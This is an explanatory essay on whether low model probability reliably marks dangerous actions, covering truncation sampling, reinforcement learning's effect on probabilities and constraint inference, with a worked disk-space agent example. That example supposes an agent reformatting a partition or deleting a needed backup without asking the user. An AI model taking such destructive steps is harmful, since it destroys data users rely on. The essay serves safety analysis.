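# Whether low model probability is a reliable marker of dangerous actions

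## What does it mean to trim low-probability actions?

Many AI systems act by choosing from a set of options, each with a probability. A language model picks its next token (a word or a piece of one) this way, and a robot controller may pick its next movement this way. An agent, meaning a language model connected to tools such as a command line, picks its next command by writing it out token by token. Likelihood trimming sets the probability of unlikely options to zero before the system chooses, and rescales the rest so that they sum to one. Developers adopted it to keep generated text coherent. It also appeals as a safety precaution because, if a model learned from ordinary human behaviour, the actions it gives a tiny probability are unusual, and many disastrous actions are unusual. But trimming can leave in harmful actions that are likely in their context and remove rare ones that are harmless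 or valuable, so how much danger it removes is an open question.

Suppose a user asks an agent to free disk space, and the agent has six options. Each has an invented probability and an invented chance of causing harm, such as destroying data the user still needs.

| Action | Probability | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Delete caches | 0.55 | 0 |
| Delete old logs | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Delete a directory named `old_backup` | 0.12 | 0.60 |
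| Move files to other storage | 0.06 | 0 |
| Ask the user | 0.015 | 0 |
| Reformat the partition | 0.005 | 1 |

The probability column describes the agent and the harm column describes the world. Likelihood trimming uses only the probabilities.

### Where the probabilities come from

A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability in a given situation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write it as a function from states to probability distributions over actions, with one function per time step. The probability column above is a policy evaluated at a single state. A language model is also a policy, where the state is the text so far and the actions are the possible next tokens. The sequence probability of a text or plan is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and it falls quickly with length. A text of 200 tokens, each with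 a probability of 0.9, has a sequence probability below one in a billion.

The usual way to get a policy is to copy somebody. The person or system whose behaviour the training copies is the demonstrator, and the resulting model is an imitator. In maximum-likelihood imitation, also known as behavioural cloning, the developer collects pairs of situations and demonstrated actions and adjusts the model to make those actions as probable as possible. The quantity to minimise is the average of −log p(a|s) over the dataset, where p(a|s) is the probability that the model gives to the demonstrated action a in situation s. As *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023) sets out, this amounts in expectation to minimising a standard measure of mismatch, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the demonstrator to the model:

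KL(d‖p) = Σ d(a) · log( d(a) / p(a) )

Here d(a) is the demonstrator's probability for action a. Because each term is weighted by d(a), the objective penalizes the imitator much more for giving very low probability to an action the demonstrator takes than for giving a little probability to one the demonstrator never takes. Suppose the demonstrator takes an action to which the imitator gave a probability of 0.005. With natural logarithms, the loss on that example is 5.3. It would be 13.8 if the imitator had given the action a probability of one in a million, and infinite if it had given it zero. Putting 0.005 on an action the demonstrator never takes adds only about 0.005 to the loss per example, because it leaves slightly less probability for the other actions.

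A model trained on this objective therefore scores better if it hedges by giving every continuation some probability. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) argue in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* that a model could safely assign zero probability only where the demonstrator does, and those places are hard to identify in natural language. They also offer an untested intuition that training practice adds to the hedging, because developers often run through the data only once, so each update comes from text that is new to the model.

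Most of these models turn raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. The exponential of a finite score is never zero, so every option gets some probability, even one that could never occur in training. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, always cuts a given string in the same way, although even a string as short as "Hello, world" could be cut in hundreds of other ways. Those other token sequences never occur in a training corpus, but the models still gave them probability. When Vieira and colleagues removed the impossible sequences from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, held-out text became easier to predict by 1.4 bits per string. Under their formula, that improvement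 implies that only about 38% of the model's probability over whole token sequences had been on ones that could occur in training. The probability given to impossible sequences at any one token is usually tiny, but it adds up over a long text.

Hewitt and colleagues model this hedging by treating an imitator's learned distribution as a mixture, with weight λ on the true distribution and 1 − λ on a nearly uniform "smoothing" distribution over all options. They call this assumption idealised. If λ is 0.97 in the disk-space example and the smoothing is exactly uniform over the six actions, each action gets 0.03/6 = 0.005 from smoothing alone. That accounts for the entire probability of reformatting the partition, which on this reading the demonstrator never does, but only a third of the probability of asking the user, which the demonstrator does now and then. The tail, meaning the options to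 which a model gives low probability in a given context, can therefore mix things that nobody demonstrated with things that people do rarely. Trimming is meant to separate the two, and a well-placed cut recovers the set of things the demonstrator might do. The derivation doesn't take harm into account, so the safety case also needs the premise that the demonstrator's possible actions are acceptable.

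### Whose probability?

"The probability of an action" can mean three different numbers, and arguments about trimming often slide between them.

The demonstrator's probability is how often the demonstrator would take the action in a given situation. Developers can't observe it directly, because a dataset records at most one choice for most situations. The reference model's probability is a computed substitute for it. A reference model is a separate model, usually trained to imitate the demonstrator, whose probabilities developers use to judge the acting system's actions. The deployed policy's probability is the one the acting system itself assigns to the action.

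If developers release an imitator as it is, its own probabilities are estimates of the demonstrator's. Chat models and agents have usually gone through further training by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more probable when they earn a high score, the reward. In the common recipe for chat models, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a model fitted to human preferences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how a penalty meanwhile keeps the policy near a reference policy, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The penalty is β times the KL divergence from the deployed policy to the reference model, so a large β means a short leash. This problem has an exact solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives:

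q(a) ∝ p(a) · exp( r(a) / β )

The best deployed policy q multiplies the reference model's probability p by exp(r/β), where r is the reward, and then rescales. Suppose the reward measures freed space, and reformatting scores 5β higher than each of the other five actions. Its weight relative to theirs grows by a factor of e⁵, about 148. After rescaling, its probability rises from 0.005 to 0.43, making it the agent's most likely action, ahead of deleting caches at 0.32. A rule that drops every action below 0.01 would remove reformatting if applied to the reference model's probabilities, but keep it if applied to the deployed policy's. Ordinary sampling software trims using the deployed policy's probabilities.

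In an imitator, a low probability is a prediction that the demonstrator would rarely take that action. After reinforcement learning, the probability depends on both the policy that training started from and what training rewarded, so the prediction can no longer be recovered from it without the reference model.

The gap between the reference model and the demonstrator also matters. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that a policy can be close to an imitator that is itself close to the demonstrator, and still be far from the demonstrator. In the disk-space example, suppose the demonstrator never reformats, the imitator gives reformatting a probability of 0.005, and the deployed policy copies the imitator exactly. The divergence from deployed policy to imitator is then zero, and the divergence from demonstrator to imitator is about 0.005, but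 the divergence from deployed policy to demonstrator is infinite because the agent sometimes does what the demonstrator never does. Cohen and colleagues add that in unfamiliar situations a careful imitator has to leave meaningful probability on actions the demonstrator would never take, since it lacks the evidence to rule them out, and that reinforcement learning can then amplify that probability. In the formula above, an action with zero probability in p keeps zero probability in q whatever the reward, but any positive probability can grow.

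### The trimming rules

The common rules share one form. For the current context, choose an allowed set A. Give every option outside A a probability of zero. Add up the probability that the options in A held between them, call the total Z, and divide by it:

p′(a) = p(a) / Z if a is in A, and 0 otherwise

The rules differ in how they choose A.

- Top-k sampling ranks the options by probability and keeps the first k.
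- Nucleus sampling, or top-p, ranks the options, adds up their probabilities from the top, and stops as soon as the running total reaches p. A is the smallest set whose probabilities sum to at least p. The rule comes from Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*.
- Min-p sampling finds the highest probability in the context, m, multiplies it by a chosen fraction b, and keeps every option with p(a) ≥ b·m. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, recommend a b between 0.05 and 0.1.

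Truncation rules such as top-p and top-k don't attach a fixed meaning to "low probability". Top-p keeps the most likely words until their combined probability reaches a set level. For a document that opens with "Donald", Hewitt and colleagues found that the language model GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p at 0.95 removes every other continuation. It can therefore discard a word with a probability of 4%, yet after the word "The", where many continuations are reasonable, it keeps more than ten thousand. Top-k always keeps the same number of words, so a small k removes good options when many words are reasonable, and a large k admits bad ones when only one or two are. Hewitt and colleagues also define an absolute floor, which keeps any word above a threshold such as 0.0003, but they point out that after "The" the threshold would have to be impractically small. A claim that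 trimming "removes improbable actions" therefore needs to specify the rule and the context.

All three rules keep the most likely action, so if that action is harmful, no choice of k, p or b will remove it.

Another problem is that the table treats each command as a single choice, while a language-model agent writes commands in tokens and the software trims tokens. If the command to reformat takes ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.59, the whole command has a probability of about 0.005. But no other token can have a probability above 0.41 at any step, so each token in the command is the most likely one, and top-k, top-p and min-p all keep it. Trimming actions would require scoring complete commands and removing the improbable ones, which the sampling rules in general use don't do.

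Those rules were meant to improve the text. Holtzman and colleagues got incoherent passages when they sampled from GPT-2 without trimming, and they blamed an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable but together over-represented. The word "risk" also has a special sense in this literature. In *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling*, Zhou, Keuper and Fritz (2024) built a tree of the sentences in English Wikipedia, checked which words follow each opening, and found the smallest allowed set that covers them all. They defined risk as the proportion by which a rule's allowed set exceeds that size. A token that would lead to a dangerous instruction adds no risk in this sense if it is a normal way to continue the sentence.

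### What the rules keep

For the disk-space agent, top-p at 0.9 keeps the three most likely actions, whose probabilities of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.12 add up to 0.92. Top-k at 3 keeps the same three. Min-p at 0.1 sets its threshold at 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055, so it also keeps the action of moving files, which has a probability of 0.06.

| Action | Before trimming | Top-p at 0.9 or top-k at 3 | Min-p at 0.1 |
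|---|---|---|---|
| Delete caches | 0.55 | 0.598 | 0.561 |
| Delete old logs | 0.25 | 0.272 | 0.255 |
| Delete `old_backup` | 0.12 | 0.130 | 0.122 |
| Move files | 0.06 | 0 | 0.061 |
| Ask the user | 0.015 | 0 | 0 |
| Reformat | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |

Every rule removes both the reformatting and the question to the user. Deleting `old_backup` remains possible under every rule and becomes slightly more likely, because the probability of the removed actions is redistributed among the remaining ones.

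Deployed systems generally combine such a rule with temperature, a setting T that divides the raw scores before the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes temperature, which reshapes the distribution, from top-k and top-p, which restrict it. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), conversational systems normally use temperature with nucleus trimming. Providers of closed products do not disclose their settings, and several frontier models now accept only the default values, so outsiders often cannot tell how much a system trims. Recommended settings for some models are public. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) uses the recommended temperature of 0.6, top-p of 0.95 and top-k of 20 for the open Qwen3 models, and the benchmark paper *AIDABench* (2026) lists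 a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 40 for a preview of Gemini 3 Pro.

The Qwen3 settings would leave the disk-space agent with the same three deletions to choose from, though the low temperature would cut the probability of deleting `old_backup` to about 0.06 by shifting probability to the caches. At temperature 2, top-p at 0.9 would restore the option of moving files, and min-p at 0.1 would restore both that option and asking the user. Temperature therefore affects which actions are trimmed, even though it has no connection to the chance of harm.

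A harm filter, by contrast, removes actions whose estimated chance of leading to harm exceeds a threshold, regardless of their probability under the model. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to tokens, keeping those with a high enough estimated chance of ending in a safe response. With a threshold of 0.1 and accurate estimates, a harm filter would remove the deletion of `old_backup` and the reformatting, and keep the other four actions.

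An action can be likely or rare, and harmful or harmless, which makes four cases. Deleting caches is likely and harmless, and trimming rightly leaves it alone. Reformatting is rare and harmful, the case the precaution is meant to catch. Deleting `old_backup` is likely and usually harmful. All three rules keep it, which makes it a miss, meaning a harmful action that the marker fails to flag. Asking the user is rare and harmless, so removing it is a false alarm. The false alarm is serious here because the user could have said whether anyone still needed the backup.

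## Why might rare actions be the dangerous ones?

Rare actions might be the dangerous ones because people tend to avoid what harms them. System administrators seldom reformat a partition that still holds somebody's files, and drivers keep out of oncoming traffic. Harmful actions should therefore be scarce in records of what people do, and a model trained on those records should give them a low probability, even though nobody labelled them as harmful. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* says engineers often prefer imitation for real-world systems partly because the data already contains the experts' safety preferences. These can include dangers that people avoid without ever mentioning them, which the writer of a list of forbidden actions might not think to include.

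### From avoidance to probability

The Boltzmann model of choice makes the argument exact. Suppose each available action a has a cost c(a), as the demonstrator feels it. The probability that the demonstrator takes a is then

P(a) = exp(−β·c(a)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(−β·c) over all the available actions, and β measures how closely choices follow cost. (This β is unrelated to the penalty weight in the reinforcement-learning formula above.) With β at zero the demonstrator picks at random, and as β grows the cheapest action takes nearly all the probability. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace the formula to Luce's axiom of choice in mathematical psychology. Roboticists now use it widely, both to infer what people want and to predict what they will do. The usual version has rewards in place of costs, which only flips the sign.

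Taking logarithms gives log P(a) = −β·c(a) − log Z. Since log Z is the same for every action in a given situation, ranking actions from most to least probable also ranks them from lowest to highest cost. The odds between two actions depend only on β and the gap between their costs. With β = 1, a gap of 7 gives odds of e⁷, or about 1,100 to 1, in favour of the lower-cost action. With β = 0.1, the same gap gives odds of only about 2 to 1, so the argument also requires demonstrators to avoid costs fairly consistently.

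Under this model, min-p trimming limits how far an action's cost can exceed the lowest available cost. An action whose probability is at least b times the highest has a cost within ln(1/b)/β of the lowest, and trimming removes all the others. For b = 0.1 and β = 1, that margin is about 2.3. If cost were the same as harm, a developer could build a harm filter from records of behaviour alone, though its threshold would depend on the least harmful action available.

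All of this holds for an imitator only so far as it estimates the demonstrator's probabilities well, and reinforcement learning can overturn the ranking.

### Cost is more than harm

Using the formula to infer costs from the disk-space agent's probabilities shows what else goes into cost. If the agent is a faithful imitator and β is 1, each action's probability implies an extra cost relative to deleting caches.

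| Action | Probability | Implied extra cost | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete caches | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete old logs | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Delete `old_backup` | 0.12 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Move files | 0.06 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Ask the user | 0.015 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Reformat | 0.005 | 4.7 | 1 |

Reformatting ranks as the most burdensome action, as the argument predicts. But asking the user ranks second, well above deleting a backup that somebody probably still needs. Asking interrupts the user and means waiting for a reply, while deleting the backup takes one command and the user bears the loss, perhaps months later.

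A simple way to write this is c(a) = effort(a) + w·harm(a), where w is the share of the harm that the demonstrator feels. Suppose an effortless action does 7 units of harm. If the demonstrator bears all of it, w is 1 and the action is about 1,100 times rarer than one that takes no effort and does no harm. If somebody else bears it and w is 0.1, the action is about half as likely as that baseline, and about 540 times more likely than a harmless action that takes 7 units of effort. Rarity would then flag the harmless, effortful action over the harmful one. Harmful acts that demonstrators commonly perform are the extreme case of this mismatch.

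An action can also be missing from the data because nobody could take it. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car on a road with a limit of 100 km/h and an engine that cannot accelerate faster than 4 m/s². Records of its driving would contain neither higher speeds nor harder acceleration, but only the speed limit relates to safety. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) deals with a version of this problem in robotics, where people can demonstrate only a restricted set of actions. A plain imitator would give low probability to movements that the demonstrators' controls ruled out, even if the robot could make them safely.

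### One act, many descriptions

Another weakness of the Boltzmann model is that its probabilities depend on how one counts the options. Suppose two equally good paths lead round an obstacle, one to the left and one to the right, so each has a probability of 0.5. If we add two more paths that barely differ from the existing right-hand path, the model assigns 0.25 to each of the four. The probability of going left has halved, although the left path has not changed.

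Bobu and colleagues tested whether people choose paths as the Boltzmann model predicts. They recruited 80 participants online, excluded 3 who failed an attention check, and asked each of the rest to choose a path across a small grid. With one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. With one on the left and three on the right, the Boltzmann model predicts that only 23% will go left, because it counts each right-hand path as a separate option. Of the 37 people in that condition, 41% went left. The researchers' alternative model, LESS, divides each path's weight by its total similarity to the paths on offer, so three near-copies count as roughly one option. It predicted 47.5%. The observed share differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. The study was small and the choice very simple, and neither model predicted that people would prefer one of the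 three right-hand paths to the other two.

Trimming can fail because one act can be worded in many ways. If an act has a hundred equally likely wordings, each gets a hundredth of its probability. At β = 1, that looks like an additional cost of 4.6, nearly the whole gap between deleting caches and reformatting the partition. Suppose an agent would ask a clarifying question with total probability 0.2, spread evenly over a hundred wordings, and would issue one particular destructive command with probability 0.01. A rule that removes complete outputs with probability below 0.005 removes every wording of the question, since each has probability 0.002, and keeps the command, although the agent is twenty times as likely to ask the question.

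The obvious remedy is to add up the probabilities of an act's different wordings before comparing the total with the threshold, but someone then has to decide which outputs count as the same act. LESS requires a list of features to measure similarity, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the wrong features might be chosen. The choice is especially delicate for commands, because two deletion commands that differ by one character can have very different consequences.

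### Most rare actions are harmless

Suppose the premises hold anyway, and nearly all harmful actions are rare. It still doesn't follow that a rare action is likely to be harmful. Take 100,000 actions that an agent proposes, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. Let 95% of the harmful ones be rare, and let 10% of all the actions be rare. (Each rare action is improbable on its own, but there are many of them, so together they can easily make up a tenth of what the agent proposes.)

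| | Rare | Not rare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,905 | 89,995 | 99,900 |
| Total | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 10,000 rare actions, 95 are harmful, which is 0.95%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly:

P(harmful | rare) = P(rare | harmful) · P(harmful) / P(rare) = 0.95 × 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.0095

So 95% of dangerous actions can be rare even though fewer than 1% of rare actions are dangerous. Rarity is still informative here, since a rare action is 9.5 times as likely to be harmful as an action picked at random, and only 1 in 18,000 of the actions that survive trimming is harmful. But the rule discards about 104 harmless actions for each harmful one, and whether that is justified depends on how useful those harmless actions were.

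The share of rare actions that are harmful also depends heavily on how common harm is overall. If 1 proposed action in 10 were harmful and the other two figures stayed the same, 95% of the rare actions would be harmful. These numbers are invented, but because of this dependence, no single figure for the reliability of rarity applies in every setting.

### When absence is evidence

People leave most things undone because they have no reason to do them, so avoiding an action is stronger evidence of danger when they did have a reason to take it. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of an expert who could reach a goal by a short route over a lower bridge, but takes a longer one because a lion lives there. The stated reward favours the short route, so by that measure the expert has made a mistake. An observer who assumes that the expert is competent can instead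 conclude that something is wrong with the lower bridge, even without knowing about the lion.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, state the inference in its strict form. If a demonstrator takes the best safe path, any better path that was physically possible must be unsafe. Their method samples these better paths and looks for a set of unsafe places that accounts for all of them. Each path shows only that at least one place along it is unsafe, so it takes several overlapping paths to find out which. The method also works when the demonstrator is slightly suboptimal, provided the error is bounded. For example, if the goal is to minimize length and demonstrations may be up to 10% longer than the shortest safe path, only paths shorter than the demonstrated length divided by 1.1 are certainly unsafe.

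Scobee and Sastry replace the certainty with probabilities. They start from a Boltzmann model of what the demonstrator would do if nothing were forbidden, and ask which prohibition would make the observed behaviour most likely. Let q be the total probability, in the unrestricted model, of all the paths that a prohibition would rule out. Ruling them out shrinks Z by a factor of 1 − q, so the probability of every remaining path grows by 1/(1 − q). If there are N independent demonstrations and none breaks the prohibition, the data become more likely by a factor of

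1 / (1 − q)^N

Suppose 20 administrators free disk space, and none reformats the partition or asks the user. A model that counts only freed space and effort might give reformatting a probability of 0.5, since one command frees everything, and asking a probability of 0.01, since asking frees nothing by itself. Assuming a ban on reformatting makes these records about a million times more likely, while assuming a ban on asking makes them only 1.2 times more likely, which is very weak evidence for that ban. This comparison therefore distinguishes reformatting from asking, whereas every trimming rule removed both.

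Constraint inference, unlike trimming, compares how often people take an action with how often they would take it if nothing prevented them. The method can't help with `old_backup`, because administrators do sometimes delete it. Scobee and Sastry point out that a single demonstration that breaks a prohibition prevents their method from learning that prohibition.

Without a limit on prohibitions, the calculation always favors forbidding everything that nobody did, because this removes the most competing paths and so gives the highest likelihood. This is the rule "absent means forbidden" again, which Scobee and Sastry call the trivial solution. To avoid it, they add one simple prohibition at a time, on a single place, action or feature, choosing whichever removes the most probability. They stop when the next prohibition would improve the fit by less than a set threshold.

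The first test of the method used a simulated 9-by-9 grid, where an agent travels from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right and is penalized for the distance it travels. From 100 simulated journeys, the method recovered prohibitions on places, on an action and on a feature of the terrain. It did not flag diagonal moves up and to the left, although the true rules forbade them. These moves lead away from the goal, so an agent would hardly ever make them even if they were allowed, and their absence from the journeys was unsurprising. With fewer than ten journeys and a very low threshold, the inferred rules fitted the data closely, but many were false.

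In their other experiment, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry had already estimated the walkers' preferences from walks across the empty floor, so they knew where people would otherwise have gone. The method found the obstacle from the detours, but it marked only some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others. A lower threshold would have marked more of the obstacle but risked more mistakes. This is good evidence that real people's detours can reveal what they are avoiding, but an object in the way of a short walk is a very easy case.

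Later work finds the same kinds of mistake. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) simulated two types of traveller on a grid, one preferring grass and the other rocks, with water that neither could enter. Their method identified the water, but it also marked some ordinary tiles as forbidden because no traveller had happened to visit them. Over 50 repetitions, about 87% of the tiles it marked were truly forbidden, and it found about 95% of the forbidden ones. They warn that if the threshold is too low, the method will mistake tiles that travellers merely dislike for forbidden ones. In their analysis, an unvisited tile carries a great deal of information if it is on a good route and almost none if it is in an out-of-the-way corner, as the formula with q predicts.

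Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, prove that if an expert's behaviour is the best that the rules permit, any alternative that earns more reward must break a rule somewhere, because otherwise the expert could have done better by switching to it. They tested this inference on simulated walking and running robots. The calculation has to include what the alternative makes possible afterwards, since a robot can gain speed now and fall over a second later.

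In the experiments, researchers randomly altered an expert's movements over 24 steps, predicted the results with a learned model of the robot's physics, and kept the versions that seemed to earn more reward. Depending on the robot, 92% to 100% of these versions broke a hidden limit, such as a maximum speed or joint angle, at some point. These rates are high partly because violations were already common. In a separate collection of poorer behaviour on the same tasks, 23% to 74% of steps broke the limit, and the selected versions broke it 1.3 to 3.75 times as often. Higher reward therefore does seem to indicate forbidden behaviour, but less strongly than the 92% to 100% figures suggest.

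Used alone, this signal also led to the trivial solution. A classifier trained only on the higher-reward alternatives rejected every step in the test data on all five robots, although the true limits allowed between 26% and 77% of them. It ranked steps from safe to unsafe fairly well, but its training data included no examples labelled safe. Robots that learned under its restrictions made almost no progress. Zhang and colleagues had to add evidence from the expert's own behaviour to get a usable boundary.

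The repaired argument requires someone to know what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists known rewards and rule-abiding demonstrations among the assumptions behind Scobee and Sastry's approach. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) relaxes the first assumption by estimating the cost function and the constraints together, within families of possibilities that the user specifies. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a learned approximation, violations on one robot rose from about 54 to 134 per 1,000 steps. Training the approximation to match the true reward's slope as well as its value brought violations down to 51, but this requires access to the true reward. On another robot, violations rose from 15 to 89, and the same training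 reduced them to 67.

The reward is easy to write down for a robot that should move forward quickly. It is much harder to write down for someone writing a web page or an administrator typing commands, so a developer can't simply apply this method to the text that language models learn from. A correctly inferred prohibition may also have nothing to do with harm. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the detour is explained by a lion on the bridge, but a toll or a closed gate would have produced the same detour.

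### Reading danger from care

An action's absence from a record of choices is also a poor guide to how bad its outcome would be. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a demonstrator takes an action with an extra cost of 10 about once for every 22,000 times they take the lowest-cost action, and one with an extra cost of 20 about once for every 485 million. A record of 10,000 choices will probably contain neither, so it can't be used to tell an unpleasant action from a catastrophic one.

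Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, propose looking at how carefully people act rather than at what they leave out. People become more careful when a catastrophe is possible. For example, someone operating a robot might slow it down when a person is nearby, and that extra care is some evidence of what the operator fears.

The test environment is a four-by-six grid with a cliff along one edge and a goal at the end of it. With each move, the player chooses a direction and a level of care, c. The intended move succeeds with probability 1 − 2^(−c); otherwise, the player moves in a random direction. Each additional level of care carries the same penalty but halves the chance of a slip.

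A simplified calculation shows why this reveals severity even if the player never falls off the cliff. Going from level c − 1 to level c lowers the chance of a slip by 2^(−c). A player who gives up one point for that reduction must expect to lose at least 2^c points in a slip, and a player who declines the next level must expect to lose no more than 2^(c+1). Someone who stops at level 3 therefore expects a slip to mean a loss of 8 to 16 points, and someone who stops at level 10 expects a loss of 1,024 to 2,048.

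As a baseline, Hanslope and Aitchison used a method that infers rewards from choices of direction alone and provably finds the right ones given unlimited data. After 10,000 simulated runs, it located the cliff and the goal but greatly underestimated the penalty for falling. Their own method recovered the severity of the penalty from 100 runs by a simulated expert with 14 levels of care. They then had a person play the game 10 times, holding a key down for longer to take more care. The resulting estimates varied considerably from place to place but still showed a very large penalty for falling.

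The comparison is only suggestive because the baseline differed in more than the care signal. It also used a different fitting procedure and a grid without random slips. The human player was one of the researchers, and the game displayed the price of each level of care. Hanslope and Aitchison leave it to future work to infer care from ordinary behaviour, such as the speed of a movement.

If that can be done, it would be relevant to the case that neither rarity nor absence identifies. Administrators do delete directories like `old_backup`, so counting missing actions won't mark the deletion as dangerous. But if they usually list the contents, check the dates and make a copy first, those precautions are evidence that a mistake would be serious. Asking the user, which trimming removed, is the same kind of precaution.

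## When does trimming lower the chance of harm?

Trimming lowers the chance of harm when the removed actions are, on average, more harmful than those that remain, because rescaling gives the removed actions' probability to the remaining ones. This can be true even if nearly all the removed actions are harmless. Removing the worst action available can still make an agent more dangerous if the removed actions are safer on average than the rest.

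### The tail against the average

Let h(a) be the chance that action a leads to harm. Before trimming, the agent's overall chance of causing harm is

H = Σ p(a) · h(a)

As before, A is the set of actions that a trimming rule keeps, and Z is their total probability. If H_A is the part of the sum that comes from A, the chance of harm after rescaling is

H′ = H_A / Z

The removed actions had a total probability of 1 − Z and contributed H − H_A to the harm, so their average chance of harm was T = (H − H_A) / (1 − Z). Rearranging gives

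H = Z · H′ + (1 − Z) · T

The original chance of harm is a weighted average of H′ and T, so it lies between them. Trimming therefore lowers the chance of harm exactly when the removed tail is more harmful than the average action, with each action weighted by its probability.

For the disk-space agent, H is 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.12 × 0.60 + 0.005 × 1 = 0.082, or 8.2%. Top-p at 0.9 removes reformatting, which always does harm, but also moving files and asking the user, which are two of the three completely harmless actions. The removed actions have a total probability of 0.08, so T is 0.005/0.08, or 6.25%. Because T is less than H, trimming raises the chance of harm to 0.077/0.92, about 8.4%.

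Other cut-offs give other answers.

| Actions kept | Average harm in the removed tail | Chance of harm afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (no trimming) | – | 8.2% |
| 5 | 100% | 7.7% |
| 4 (same as min-p at 0.1) | 25% | 7.9% |
| 3 (same as top-p at 0.9) | 6.25% | 8.4% |
| 2 | 38.5% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 18.2% | 0 |

The chance of harm drops by a large amount only when the rule is strict enough to remove the third most likely action, deleting `old_backup`, so tightening the rule does not steadily make it safer.

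Top-p at 0.9 would lower the chance of harm if the likely actions were safer. Suppose the backup is probably obsolete, so that deleting it has a 30% chance of causing harm instead of 60%. Actions in the tail still have a 6.25% chance of causing harm, but the average across all actions is now 4.6%, and trimming lowers it to about 4.5%. If deleting the backup were completely safe, trimming would lower the chance of harm from 1% to 0.54%. Trimming helps as long as the chance that the backup is needed is below 44%. So whether removing a tail lowers the chance of harm depends partly on the actions outside it.

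Trimming can lower the chance of harm even when most of the tail is harmless. In the earlier example of 100,000 proposed actions, fewer than 1% of the rare ones were harmful, but that rate was still far above the average, so removing them made the agent safer.

For a single choice, trimming can also lower the chance of harm by a larger factor than it can raise it. H_A can't exceed H, so H′ is at most H/Z. If the rule keeps at least 90% of the probability, the chance of harm can grow by a factor of at most 1.11, but it falls to zero if all the harm is in the trimmed tail.

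Weighting harms by severity can also reverse the result. The calculation so far treats a lost backup and a wiped partition as equally bad, but the same criterion works if we replace h(a) with the expected severity of the harm from a. If harm from deleting logs or the backup counts as 1 and harm from reformatting counts as 20, top-p trimming lowers the expected severity from 0.177 to 0.084. Trimming with top-p at 0.9 lowers the expected severity as long as reformatting is more than about 1.34 times as bad as the other harms. A developer who is mainly worried about rare catastrophes therefore has more reason to trim than one who wants to reduce the number of incidents.

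### Single steps and whole plans

Agents usually make a series of choices, and harm may come long after the choice that led to it. The criterion covers this if h(a) counts all the harm that might follow action a when the agent carries on untrimmed. Suppose that, in every context, the tail is at least as harmful by this measure as the average action. Then trimming at every step can't raise the total chance of harm. At the last step, this is the result for a single choice. At the step before it, the remaining actions are no more harmful on average than the original ones, and trimming the last step doesn't make what follows them more harmful. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step.

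That condition is hard to meet, and a sampling rule can't check it because it has access only to next-step probabilities. Suppose a harmful plan takes ten steps, each with a probability of 0.3 given the steps before it. A rule that removes any step with a probability below 0.05 would keep all ten, even though the whole plan has a probability of 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million.

Putting the threshold on the probability of the whole sequence instead would penalize long texts, because that probability falls as tokens are added. A harmless text whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 becomes less likely than the ten-step plan by its 115th token. Any fixed threshold that rejects the plan would therefore also reject every such text of 115 tokens or more.

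Correcting for length fixes this case. The geometric mean of the step probabilities is 0.3 for the plan and 0.9 for the text, so a threshold between those values separates them. But an average can hide a single improbable step. If one token in a 200-token text has a probability of 0.001 and the others stay at 0.9, the geometric mean falls only from 0.90 to 0.87. A threshold on single steps would easily catch that token, though it misses the ten-step plan.

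Trimming at every step also raises the limit on how much trimming can increase the probability of harm. Each step divides the probability of the chosen token by the Z of its context, so the probability of a surviving sequence is divided by the product of all the Zs. With top-p at 0.95, each Z is at least 0.95. Over 100 steps the product can be as low as 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0059, so a surviving sequence can become up to 169 times as likely. The probability of a harmful plan could rise from 0.01% to 1.7%.

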